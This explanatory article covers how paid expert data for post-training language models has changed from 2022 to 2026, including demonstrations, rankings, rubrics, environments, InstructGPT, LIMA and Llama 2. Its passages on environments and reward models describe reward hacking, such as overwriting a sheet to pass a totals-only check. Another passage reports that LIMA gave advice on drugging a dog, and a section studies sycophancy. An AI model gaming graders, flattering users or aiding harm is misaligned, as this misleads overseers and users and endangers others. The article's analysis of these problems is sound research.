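# Expert Human Data for Training Frontier AI Models: How the Types in Demand Have Changed

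## What people are paid to produce when a language model is trained

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers make one in two stages. The first, pre-training, uses an enormous body of existing writing, including web pages, books, scientific articles and computer code. Software hides parts of this text, the model predicts them, and the software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers after each error. Hardly anyone writes new material for this stage. According to a customer guide from Mercor, a San Francisco company that sells training data, experts at most help select the existing text. The resulting model can continue almost any document but makes a poor assistant. It may well follow a question with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

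Post-training covers everything after that and uses most of the paid expert work. Its two main methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the model learns to imitate example answers or sequences of actions. In RL, the model makes attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. People can therefore supply either examples to imitate or a way to score attempts. Models and programs can do some of this work too, and the training data they produce is called synthetic data.

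### One request, six products

Suppose a company has two spreadsheets for March. One lists employees' expense claims, with 40 rows totaling $6,468. The other is the company card statement, with 39 rows totaling $6,270. The company asks a model to reconcile the two and explain the $198 difference. The right answer is that someone entered a $180 hotel bill twice and typed a $46 taxi fare as $64. A developer who wants a model to get this right could hire a bookkeeper and ask for any of six things.

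A demonstration is an answer or a sequence of actions that a person produces for the model to imitate. In the simplest case, the bookkeeper writes the reply that a good assistant would give, naming the hotel bill and the taxi fare and showing that they account for the gap. Workers often call this a "golden output", according to Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge (2026), which draws on interviews with more than 30 of them. Some also write out each step that led to the answer, worded as a chatbot's own reasoning.

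For a preference ranking, the model writes two or more answers to the same prompt and the person ranks them. Answer A finds both errors but adds four paragraphs of advice on good bookkeeping, while answer B is concise but misses the one involving the taxi. The bookkeeper prefers A. The most common format, according to Lambert in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is a graded scale, such as five points from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, with a tie in the middle. Early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties, and then reduced each judgment to A or B for training. The developer uses thousands of these judgments to train a reward model, a second model that can score any answer.

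Rankings are useful because people find it much easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. The preferred answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative shown. But developers cannot simply stockpile rankings as they can demonstrations, because, as Lambert explains, rankings work best when the answers come from the current family of models.

A step label is a person's judgment of one step in a model's written reasoning. Say the model notices that the $198 gap divides evenly by nine and concludes that someone swapped two digits in a single entry. Bookkeepers use this check because swapping two digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine. Here the conclusion is wrong because the gap comes from two separate mistakes, one of them a duplicate. The bookkeeper marks the earlier steps right and this one wrong.

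A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, written for one task, that a grader (a program or model) uses to score answers. For the expense sheets, the bookkeeper might give five points for finding the duplicate hotel bill, five for the taxi fare and two for showing that the errors add up to $198, and subtract four if the answer alters the card statement to force a match. Software engineers need rubrics less, because a program can run their code to test whether it works. No comparable test exists for most financial analysis or advertising copy, which is why, in Dzieza's account, AI companies have collectively spent billions of dollars on professionals to write the criteria. A rubric may take hours to write, but a grader can then apply it to any number of attempts.

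The last two products involve action as well as text. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations, reasoning and actions in one attempt at a task. To record one, the bookkeeper opens both files in a spreadsheet program, sorts both sheets by date, matches the rows, finds the one that doesn't match and corrects the fare, while other software logs the screen, clicks and keystrokes. A trajectory recorded this way is a kind of demonstration, and developers also use it for SFT.

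An environment task has two parts. The environment is the software and files the model works with and the actions it may take. The task is an instruction and a grader that decides whether the model carried it out. The bookkeeper would supply the two files with the errors planted in them, the instruction, and a check that the finished sheet has one hotel row, a $46 taxi fare and no other changes. The check for other changes is needed because, if the grader compared only the totals, the model could pass by pasting the card statement over the claims. Earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require is called reward hacking. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and start-ups for the research group Epoch AI, and the interviewees consistently put resistance to reward hacking first among the qualities of a good environment. Difficulty also matters, because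 the model has nothing to learn from comparing its attempts if the pass rate, the share of attempts that the grader accepts, is 0% or 100%.

By this point the bookkeeper has stopped answering the question and started setting an exam.

### Developers, vendors and experts

Most of this work reaches developers through data vendors, which recruit people and sell the data or environments they produce. Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI, Turing and Handshake are among the larger ones. Dzieza counts about half a dozen AI companies that buy in bulk. Some developers also do part of the work in-house, which avoids paying the vendor's margin and keeps their priorities private. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more" of this.

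A purchase begins with a contract and a long document of instructions, full of corner cases. Lambert says a typical, fairly small order for preference rankings costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with a delivery every week. The developer expects to discard more of the early batches than the later ones, tightens the instructions, and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, so a developer who realises halfway through that data collected later would be more useful often cannot simply postpone. Lambert thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of such data is never used in a final model.

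One of Dzieza's interviewees, a former freelance journalist whom the article calls Katya, passed an interview with an AI system, signed a contract, installed monitoring software and joined a chat channel where hundreds of people were already at work. Each of them wrote a prompt, then the ideal response, then a detailed checklist, or rubric, of what made it ideal. A task took several hours, and the result then went to reviewers. Other people in the same chain only grade rubrics, or grade answers against them. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client", and the project stopped two days after Katya started.

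People do all this in an annotation tool, the software in which they write, rank, edit or check training data. Anthropic built one of the earliest tools for rankings for its 2022 research. It let workers talk with the model, choose between two candidate replies, and add notes or an overall rating. Lambert thinks designing these tools is still more art than science, because few people have studied how small changes to the screen affect workers' judgments.

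The hard part of producing expert data is quality control. Vendors forbid workers to use AI because they are selling verified human expertise, and some track working time to the second. Time pressure can lead workers to use AI anyway. A retail specialist told Dzieza that when the target time for a task fell from eight hours to three and a half, she switched the tracker off, had chatbots help her write the prompt, and asked another chatbot to make it sound more human. Nobody knows how often this happens. The founder of one environment company told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard", but that managing them and checking their work is hard.

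The word "expert" covers a wide range of work and pay. At the low end, an illustrator tagged Instagram videos for $21 an hour on a project with about 5,000 other workers, until the vendor closed it and offered the same job under a new name at $16. Data Annotation, the subsidiary through which Surge hires, was advertising $25 to $50 an hour for generalists in August 2026 and $75 to $150 for specialists in engineering, law, medicine and finance, according to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies. At the top, the advertised rate for lawyers was $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Buyers want people who can tell good work from bad in a particular field, and the field can be almost anything. One listing sought experts in "North American early to mid-teen humor". A physician can say which omission in a medical answer is dangerous,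 and a software engineer can say which of two working programs will be harder to maintain. Knowing where current models fail also helps, because developers often want only the tasks that their model cannot yet do.

Advertised rates are a poor guide to what people earn. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), or an average of roughly $133 each. A lawyer on $400 an hour would make that in twenty minutes, so most of these contractors must work short days or earn much lower rates, or both.

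### From 2022 to 2026

In rough outline, demand moved as follows.

- **2022:** Developers pay people to write example answers and to choose between answers that models have written. OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a product of this kind of work, in November.
- **2023:** Rankings become a repeated exercise. Meta collects them in 14 rounds for its Llama 2 models.
- **2024:** OpenAI trains its o1 model by RL on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check. Several research teams try having academics write out their reasoning step by step, and find that people struggle to do it.
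- **2025:** Attention turns to RL in fields without automatic checks, and so to rubrics and graders. Surge sets up an internal organisation for environments by September.
- **2026:** Simulated workplaces become a main line of business. Mercor buys Deeptune, a start-up whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI systems to practise in.

Much of the middle of this outline comes from Manu Sharma, chief executive of the vendor Labelbox, who described the change in *The Data Factory*, a mid-2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. By then nearly every AI developer Sharma knew of was concentrating on data for RL. The boundaries between years are less clear than a list suggests. Contrary Research, for instance, places o1 in a phase of demonstrations and rankings that ran from 2022 to 2024, although RL on checkable problems set that model apart.

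Developers still buy the older types of data alongside the newer ones. Katya's project, which ran well after rubrics had become popular, required a demonstration and a rubric in the same sitting. According to Contrary Research, Mercor sells fine-tuning data, rankings, rubrics and environments. Environments also create new demand for examples to imitate, because developers use successful trajectories from them for SFT. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees saw SFT growing, especially for teaching models to alternate between thinking and using tools. The practical reason is that SFT can use a single good trajectory, whereas RL needs a reliable grader and many attempts that differ in quality. Developers behind the frontier rely on SFT even more, because large-scale RL is difficult to run. In *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, Malone (2026) listed three things professionals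 were doing in November, which were reviewing AI-generated work, demonstrating how they approach problems and evaluating answers, and two of the three would have been familiar in 2022.

This is good evidence that the older products survive. It says nothing about their share of the total, for which no public figures exist.

### Limits of the public record

Secrecy is the first obstacle. One Mercor agreement that Dzieza quotes lets workers describe their jobs only in phrases like "providing expertise in XYZ domain". Workers are so wary of breaking the rules that they invent substitutes for project codenames. People on a project called Raven, for example, call it Poe in public. Developers treat their criteria for choosing data and their labelling procedures as trade secrets, and several rivals share the same vendors. When hackers broke into Mercor's systems in March 2026, Meta suspended its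 work with the company and OpenAI began an investigation, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Vendors may not know how customers use their products. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be "pretty hard to answer" whether customers used the company's environments for RL or to generate trajectories for imitation.

The people who do talk about this work usually have a commercial interest in it. Labelbox sponsored the podcast on which Sharma appeared, as the host disclosed. Lambert reports that some vendors have named companies as customers without having worked with them. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* of "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train models, but press reports put the number working at about 30,000.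 Five million people sharing $4 million a day would each get about 80 cents, so the larger figure presumably counts everyone who has signed up.

Published research is more reliable but incomplete. As of 2026, according to Lambert, no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. This is partly because the default terms of the usual contracts often prohibit buyers from releasing the data. Nobody outside the leading developers knows how much of the preference data behind their latest models comes from people and how much comes from other models. The existing studies come from organisations that had some reason to publish, and rubrics and environments sold under exclusive contracts are probably the least visible work. The early years are better documented, in part because OpenAI released the instructions it gave labellers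 for its InstructGPT model.

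## InstructGPT: written answers and the first rankings

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). GPT-3 had learned only to continue text. When OpenAI's researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing assignments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used paid human data to fix this. OpenAI applied SFT using answers that labellers wrote, trained a reward model on their rankings of the model's answers, and then used RL to raise the scores the reward model gave. It called the resulting models InstructGPT.

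OpenAI's researchers had already used rankings to train models to summarise text. With InstructGPT, they applied the method to almost anything customers asked for.

### The labellers and their output

OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. Candidates flagged passages likely to provoke strong negative feelings and ranked sets of model answers, and the researchers compared both with their own judgments. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. OpenAI wanted a varied team but could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates to name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and a score of 6 for writing, though the final choice was subjective.

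None of this tested professional knowledge. No labeller was a programmer, according to *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (2022), Andresen's write-up of a talk by Ouyang. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 17 had at least an undergraduate degree, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. The InstructGPT paper's acknowledgements thank an Alexej Savreux. Geo News' *$15/hour contractors fuelling ChatGPT's power* (2023) describes a man of that name in Kansas City who had earlier made fast-food sandwiches and worked as a custodian.

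The training data came in three sets.

| Training set | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | One written answer |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 | An ordering of 4 to 9 answers |
| RL | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Labellers had to write most of the early prompts because customers knew GPT-3 would not follow plain instructions and rarely gave it any. Once a first version of InstructGPT trained on demonstrations was available, customers supplied the prompts.

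The number of demonstrations overstates how much labellers wrote, because researchers often made several training examples from a single labeller's instruction by recombining the samples that came with it. The answers, an early form of the "golden outputs" that experts now spend hours on, were also short, often a sentence or two. Half the answers to labellers' own prompts were 18 tokens or fewer, a token being a word or a piece of one. The median for customers' prompts was 39 tokens.

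### What SFT does with a written answer

A language model writes one token at a time. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

log P(answer | prompt) = Σ log P(token | prompt and all earlier tokens)

SFT adjusts the parameters to make this sum larger for the answers in the training set. Suppose the bookkeeper from the expense example writes "Someone entered the hotel bill twice", and the model, given everything up to "bill", gives "twice" a 5% probability. The loss for that token, the quantity that training reduces, is −log 0.05, or about 3.0. If training raises the probability to 50%, the loss falls to about 0.7.

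The same arithmetic applies to everything the writer typed. If the bookkeeper had written "three times" by mistake, training would have made that mistake more likely, along with any padding or typing errors around it. The whole answer therefore has to be worth imitating, which takes more than knowing the solution. The writer also cannot mark which parts matter most, and training never compares one of the model's own bad answers with a better one.

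Unreliable contributors measurably harm the models trained on their answers. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, fine-tuned small models on multiple-choice answers from simulated annotators, some of whom were right only 10% of the time. Ordinary SFT, which weights all annotators equally, scored five points lower on average than a method that learned how reliable each annotator was. That figure doesn't apply to free-form answers, which have no answer key and contain errors that are harder to spot.

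Close imitation is also not the same as quality. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on the demonstrations 16 times. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting the exact wording of answers it had not seen, but people liked its output more as training continued. This is presumably because most requests have many good replies, and the writer chose only one.

### Turning rankings into scores

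For the ranking set, a labeller read one prompt with four to nine model answers and ranked the answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Nine answers take perhaps twice as long to read as four but yield six times as many comparisons. Across 33,207 prompts, this gives about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, less any ties.

The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter relative of GPT-3, altered to output a single number, r, for any prompt and answer. For each pair its loss was:

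loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_other), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the predicted chance that a labeller would prefer it is σ(1), or about 73%, and the loss is 0.31. Equal scores mean a 50% chance and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred answer scores one point lower, the chance is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training therefore makes its largest corrections where the scores contradict the labeller's choice. Once the preferred answer leads by three points, the loss is only 0.05, so widening the lead can reduce it very little.

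Since only differences count, the scores have no natural zero. OpenAI shifted them so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

The 36 pairs from one ranking give less information than 36 separate judgments would, because each answer appears in eight of the pairs. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all the rankings, the reward model began to memorise its training data within a single pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

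Labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues consider this high for such a complex task, and it is close to the 73% agreement among researchers who had compared summaries. Still, another labeller would have judged about one comparison in four differently, and OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons to save money. A second group, hired without any screening, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%, so the screening test evidently did not make labellers more consistent with one another.

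In a test that split the labellers into five groups, the reward model predicted the choices of a group it had not trained on 69.6% of the time, nearly as well as a person. It could therefore stand in for the labellers in the RL stage, where the model answered each of about 31,000 customer prompts roughly eight times and the reward model scored every answer. A penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model limited reward hacking, which here would mean producing text that the reward model overrates.

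### The annotation tool and the instructions

The InstructGPT paper shows two of the labellers' screens, both for judging answers. It doesn't show the screen on which they wrote answers, but it describes an early form that asked for a general instruction and several examples of it, for which text boxes would have been enough.

The first is a rating form, with the prompt on the left and one answer on the right. The labeller rates the answer from 1 to 7, then goes through a list of yes/no questions, such as whether it fails to follow the instruction, gives harmful advice or expresses a moral judgment. The form also has a timer and a skip button. Labellers skipped prompts that were too unclear or needed expertise they lacked. Developers later hired specialists for the prompts that needed expertise.

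After rating each answer, the labeller moved to a ranking screen and sorted the answers into columns from best to worst. The researchers encouraged ties between answers of similar quality but dropped them from the reward model's training data.

Labellers worked from written instructions and could ask researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. According to the published excerpt, answers should be helpful, truthful and harmless. They should not assume that "football" means American football. The model may invent context when writing to Socrates, but when replying to a real email it may not make up that the sender has a free weekend. In borderline cases, labellers were to consider which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant trying to help them.

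Labellers prioritised helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. They therefore judged the finished models by a somewhat different standard from the one used to train them.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, objects that words like "harmless" leave a labeller unsure whether to apply company policy, the community's standard or their own. Coyne thinks this vagueness may partly explain low agreement between labellers. The page of examples and trade-off rules clears up some of it but doesn't specify whose standard counts. In practice the standard was largely OpenAI's, since its researchers wrote the rules, handled the difficult cases and chose labellers partly for agreeing with them.

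### What the labellers preferred

The main result was that labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion, more than 100 times as many. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt.

Demonstrations and rankings both contributed. Labellers preferred the full InstructGPT to the version trained on demonstrations alone about 73% of the time. That simpler version, trained on fewer than 13,000 examples, in turn beat two GPT-3 models that the researchers had fine-tuned on about a million examples each from academic datasets. Those datasets consisted largely of tasks with easily checked answers, like classification, whereas more than half of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or ideas. The comparison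 is among the paper's best evidence that a small paid dataset suited to customers' requests can be more useful than a much larger academic one.

Training InstructGPT from GPT-3 cost little. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reports that it took about 20,000 hours of human feedback, or some 500 hours per labeller, and less than 2% of the computing used to pre-train GPT-3. At $15 an hour, the wages would have come to $300,000. That is less than the $500,000 Lambert gives for a fairly small order of rankings, although a vendor's price covers more than wages.

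These percentages measure the preferences of a particular group of judges, most of whom had also produced the training data. The unscreened judges, who had produced none of it, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not simply learned the preferences of the people who trained it. But these judges came from the same two suppliers. The test prompts came from new customers, but for most of the project OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards those employees' networks. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) acknowledges that these results don't guarantee a match with the preferences of any broader group.

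The models that labellers preferred were not always more accurate either. The larger InstructGPT models gave truthful answers more often than GPT-3, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on a test of truthfulness than a GPT-3 of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged so much because they had told labellers to reward humility. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately.

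### LIMA and the case for fewer demonstrations

If relevance matters more than volume, a developer might need far fewer than 13,000 demonstrations. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LIMA* by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on 1,000 examples, with no rankings and no RL. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, lightly edited 50 from an academic dataset, and wrote the other 200 themselves in a consistent style. They filtered strictly, requiring, for example, that a Stack Exchange answer have a score of at least 10 and not use the first person.

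Crowd workers then compared LIMA with other models on 300 prompts. They judged its answers at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65% of cases. Against GPT-4, then the strongest model available, LIMA did as well or better in 43% of cases. It also usually beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 machine-generated examples.

Smaller experiments suggested why. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score by half a point on a six-point scale, but using up to 16 times as many filtered answers brought no improvement. ChatGPT graded the model's responses. All the extra data came from one site, so the result shows only that adding more answers from that site didn't help.

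In LIMA, Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model gets almost all its knowledge from pre-training and that demonstrations mainly teach it a style of reply. OpenAI had similarly described InstructGPT's training as a way to "unlock" abilities GPT-3 already had. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still presents LIMA as a lesson in choosing a few good examples.

LIMA used far fewer examples than InstructGPT, but it didn't use less text. Its answers were long, with those from wikiHow averaging 1,811 tokens. Multiplying average lengths by counts gives about 690,000 tokens of answers for LIMA and about 620,000 for all of InstructGPT's demonstrations, including those held back for testing. The two models split text into tokens differently, so these totals are only roughly comparable.

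The model also did poorly on tasks that its examples didn't cover well. In six of ten live conversations, it failed to follow a request within three exchanges. Adding 30 sample dialogues cut the failures from 15 turns in 42 to 1 in 46, but someone had to notice the problem first. With only 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests, the model responded unsafely to four of ten malicious prompts, and it gave dosing advice to a user who wanted to drug a neighbour's dog. Zhou and colleagues say that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, and that writing such examples takes mental effort that is hard to scale up.

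LIMA therefore weakened the case for buying ordinary written answers in bulk, but good ones were still needed. Ouyang had already said in 2022 that supervised learning was no longer OpenAI's main tool. Meta soon shifted its spending towards rankings for Llama 2. Demonstrations became prominent again later, when developers wanted models to operate software.

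## Llama 2: from writing answers to choosing between them

In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models that developers could download and run. Meta's paper, *Llama 2* (2023), describes in unusual detail how the company moved its annotation effort from demonstrations to rankings. Meta began supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with public datasets but found that many lacked variety and quality. It set aside millions of those examples and used several thousand from vendors instead, which notably improved the results. Meta stopped buying demonstrations once it had 27,540.

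Meta stopped collecting demonstrations partly because of a check on 180 examples. Researchers compared answers written by annotators with answers from the fine-tuned model and found the model's were often just as good. The check was small and informal, and the paper doesn't report how often this happened. But if a model can already write what an annotator would write, there is little point in paying for more demonstrations. Meta shifted its effort to comparisons between answers and collected 1,418,091 of them, more than 50 for every demonstration.

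### Why choosing costs less than writing, and when it doesn't

Many of Meta's researchers initially preferred demonstrations because SFT uses every token of a written answer, whereas a bare choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. RL also had a reputation for instability. *Llama 2* reports that RL nevertheless proved highly effective, particularly given how little time and money it took.

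The paper also points to differences between writers, since SFT trains a model to copy careless answers along with good ones. People are arguably more consistent when they compare answers, so a reward model soon learns to give the careless ones low scores. A model that only copies people can also hardly outdo the best of them. Rankings avoid this limit because people can judge answers that are better than any they could write themselves.

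Rankings can also replace human-written demonstrations. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the best one is used for SFT. Meta used only this method for the early versions of its chat model and added a standard RL algorithm later. The third version got worse at rhyming, which Meta fixed by adding the best answers from earlier versions back into the training data. For the next generation, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes choosing the best of 10 to 30 answers per prompt. By then, models were producing most of Meta's fine-tuning data.

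Choosing between answers saves little work when a rater can't easily see which is better. Suppose one reply about the expense sheets explains, clearly and confidently, that a single entry with two swapped digits accounts for the $198 gap. Another names the hotel bill and the taxi fare but is clumsily written. To choose correctly, the rater has to open both sheets and find the errors, which is most of the work of writing the answer. A hurried rater may just pick the better-written reply. Lambert lists length, formatting and a strong opening among the things that sway people.

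*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), from the company Skywork AI, tested how much a reward model improves when annotators get more help. The same annotators checked three similar sets of existing comparisons, and the researchers trained a reward model on each. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the model's average test score rose by 0.4 points from a baseline of 71.0. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had AI-written notes on what to look for, and 3.2 points when they also had search engines and AI assistants and had to look up facts and have code run. Careful checking is slow, though, and *AltRA-Test* (2026) notes that an annotator verifying the facts in long documents can complete only a few.

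### Grades and margins

InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time. Meta showed its annotators only two, mainly to collect as wide a range of prompts as possible. It also asked them how much better the chosen answer was. The four options were "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", and "negligibly better or unsure".

The reward loss used for InstructGPT treats a clear win and a near-tie alike. Meta subtracted a margin, m, that depended on the grade:

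loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_other − m)

Suppose the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other. For a near-tie, the margin m is 0 and the loss is 0.31. If the annotator called the preferred answer significantly better and m is 3, the loss is 2.13, so training pushes the two scores much further apart.

Meta tried two sets of margins, one with small values and one with large values. It measured accuracy as how often the reward model gave the higher score to the answer the annotator had chosen.

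| Annotator's grade | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small margin | Accuracy, large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All comparisons | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

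The margin added only about half a point overall. Accuracy varied far more between grades. The model was right on about four in five clear wins but barely more than half of near-ties. For Llama 3, Meta trained on pairs in the top two grades and discarded the rest, so it paid for judgments it never used. Such losses can be large. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that ties make up 26% of the judgments in MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two crowd workers judge each pair.

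### Why rankings age

Meta collected its comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first week to 249,356 in the last, because more annotators had joined and the existing ones had become faster. Nearly a third of the total came in the last two weeks.

Meta collected comparisons in batches because a reward model is reliable only for the kind of answer it was trained on. Early pairs might often include an obvious blunder, such as a reply that ignores the question. Once the reward model has learned to penalise the blunder and the chat model has learned to avoid it, the old pairs do little to help the reward model tell two competent replies apart. Meta therefore had annotators compare answers from its latest chat models before each new round of training.

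The annotators' work got harder over time. They began with simple prompts and moved on to complex ones, and as the answers improved, a much larger share of the pairs they compared were near-ties. Even so, the reward model's accuracy was still rising with more data.

Old rankings lose value, but they don't become useless. Meta also trained on public comparisons of other models' answers and saw no harm from them. For Llama 3, which went through six rounds, the reward model learned from every batch, while a second method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), used mainly the latest ones. DPO trains the chat model on the pairs themselves, with no separate reward model. In place of a reward score it uses:

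r = β × log [ P_new(answer | prompt) / P_start(answer | prompt) ]

The implicit reward in direct preference optimization (DPO) measures how much more probable training has made an answer, scaled by a constant β, which was 0.1 for Llama 3. Recent batches of comparisons suit DPO because their answers resemble what the model would now write. According to Lambert, few developers have properly documented the need for fresh comparisons.

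### What the annotation tool had to do

For Llama 2, an annotator wrote a prompt and two variants of the model answered it, so the tool needed live connections to models that kept changing. Conversations averaged about four turns. Lambert explains that such conversations usually continue from the chosen answer, so the models have to respond in real time. The speed of a reply can also affect judgment, because users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it answers too fast.

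Meta collected safety rankings separately, with their own instructions, because an answer can be both helpful and dangerous, as detailed bomb-making instructions are. Annotators wrote prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour and chose the answer they preferred, and Meta also recorded whether each answer was safe. In 18% of the safety comparisons only the preferred answer was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. A ranking alone wouldn't show that the preferred answer in that last group was unsafe. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Adding a term to the safety model's loss raised the share of unsafe answers it caught from 73% to 90%.

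Llama 3's process added an editing step. After choosing, annotators could improve the preferred answer, either by changing it themselves or by telling the model what to fix. Some prompts then had three answers, ranked from best to worst: edited, chosen and rejected. This brought back some of the writing Meta had cut, but annotators now started from a decent draft and could concentrate on its faults.

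### Do raters reward flattery?

A model that learns from people's choices may learn to tell them what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports Sharma and colleagues' finding that people are more likely to prefer answers that match a user's views. It adds that raters working under the same conditions may share a bias, in which case checking whether they agree won't remove it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that some kinds of sycophancy grow stronger after training on rankings. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, though the incident doesn't prove that paid raters were to blame.

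Researchers at Meta reply that the bias is real but weak. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to measure how far each answer validated the user in three sets of human comparisons. In all three, people preferred the more validating answer more often than the less validating one. The difference, as a share of all pairs, was 10.6 percentage points among Anthropic's crowd workers, 8.6 on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

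However, the averages hide a bad case. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Arena voters favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 points among Anthropic's crowd workers. Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly the other way. The reply is therefore much more convincing when applied to recruited annotators than to website visitors.

Bad stylistic habits are easier to deal with. Lambert says developers can detect and reduce a bias towards length or formatting during training. For Llama 3, Meta wrote rules to deal with excessive emojis, exclamation marks and apologies.

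Replacing the raters with an AI judge would not necessarily prevent flattery either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using AI judges whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. They had picked these values as likely to cause trouble. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down.

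### How far AI models have replaced the raters

In AI feedback, a model reads two answers and picks one, often by following written principles. Anthropic researchers introduced the method in 2022. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reports that, for summaries and helpful dialogue, people showed no significant preference between models trained on AI choices and models trained on human choices. The same overview calls human feedback "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback low-noise, high-bias.

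*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) had three doctoral students and six models judge 300 pairs of answers in Chinese. The students agreed with one another 77% to 80% of the time, the models agreed with the students 74% to 90% of the time, and the models agreed with one another 90% to 96% of the time. A model can therefore agree with a person as often as another person does. But a second model is a weaker check than the high agreement between models suggests, because both may make the same mistakes.

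*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts a human comparison at about $1.30 in wages and a synthetic one at 1 to 2 cents, including the cost of generating the conversation. At those rates, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would cost about $1.8 million if people made them and less than $30,000 if models did.

The researchers then trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on equal budgets. Synthetic data brought most of its benefit within a few hundred dollars and then levelled off. Human data matched it on helpfulness only when they spent $13,000, and for just two of the three models, and never matched it on summaries. Splitting the money between the two sources didn't help. Human data also varied a great deal, and one dataset, which inferred preferences from Reddit votes, left the models worse than before training.

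Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, reached a result more favourable to human data. They trained reward models on 45,000 human votes from Arena, on 110,000 labels from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, or on both. The human votes alone gave the best predictions. Combining the two did better only after the researchers used a small set of trusted comparisons to learn how much weight to give each example.

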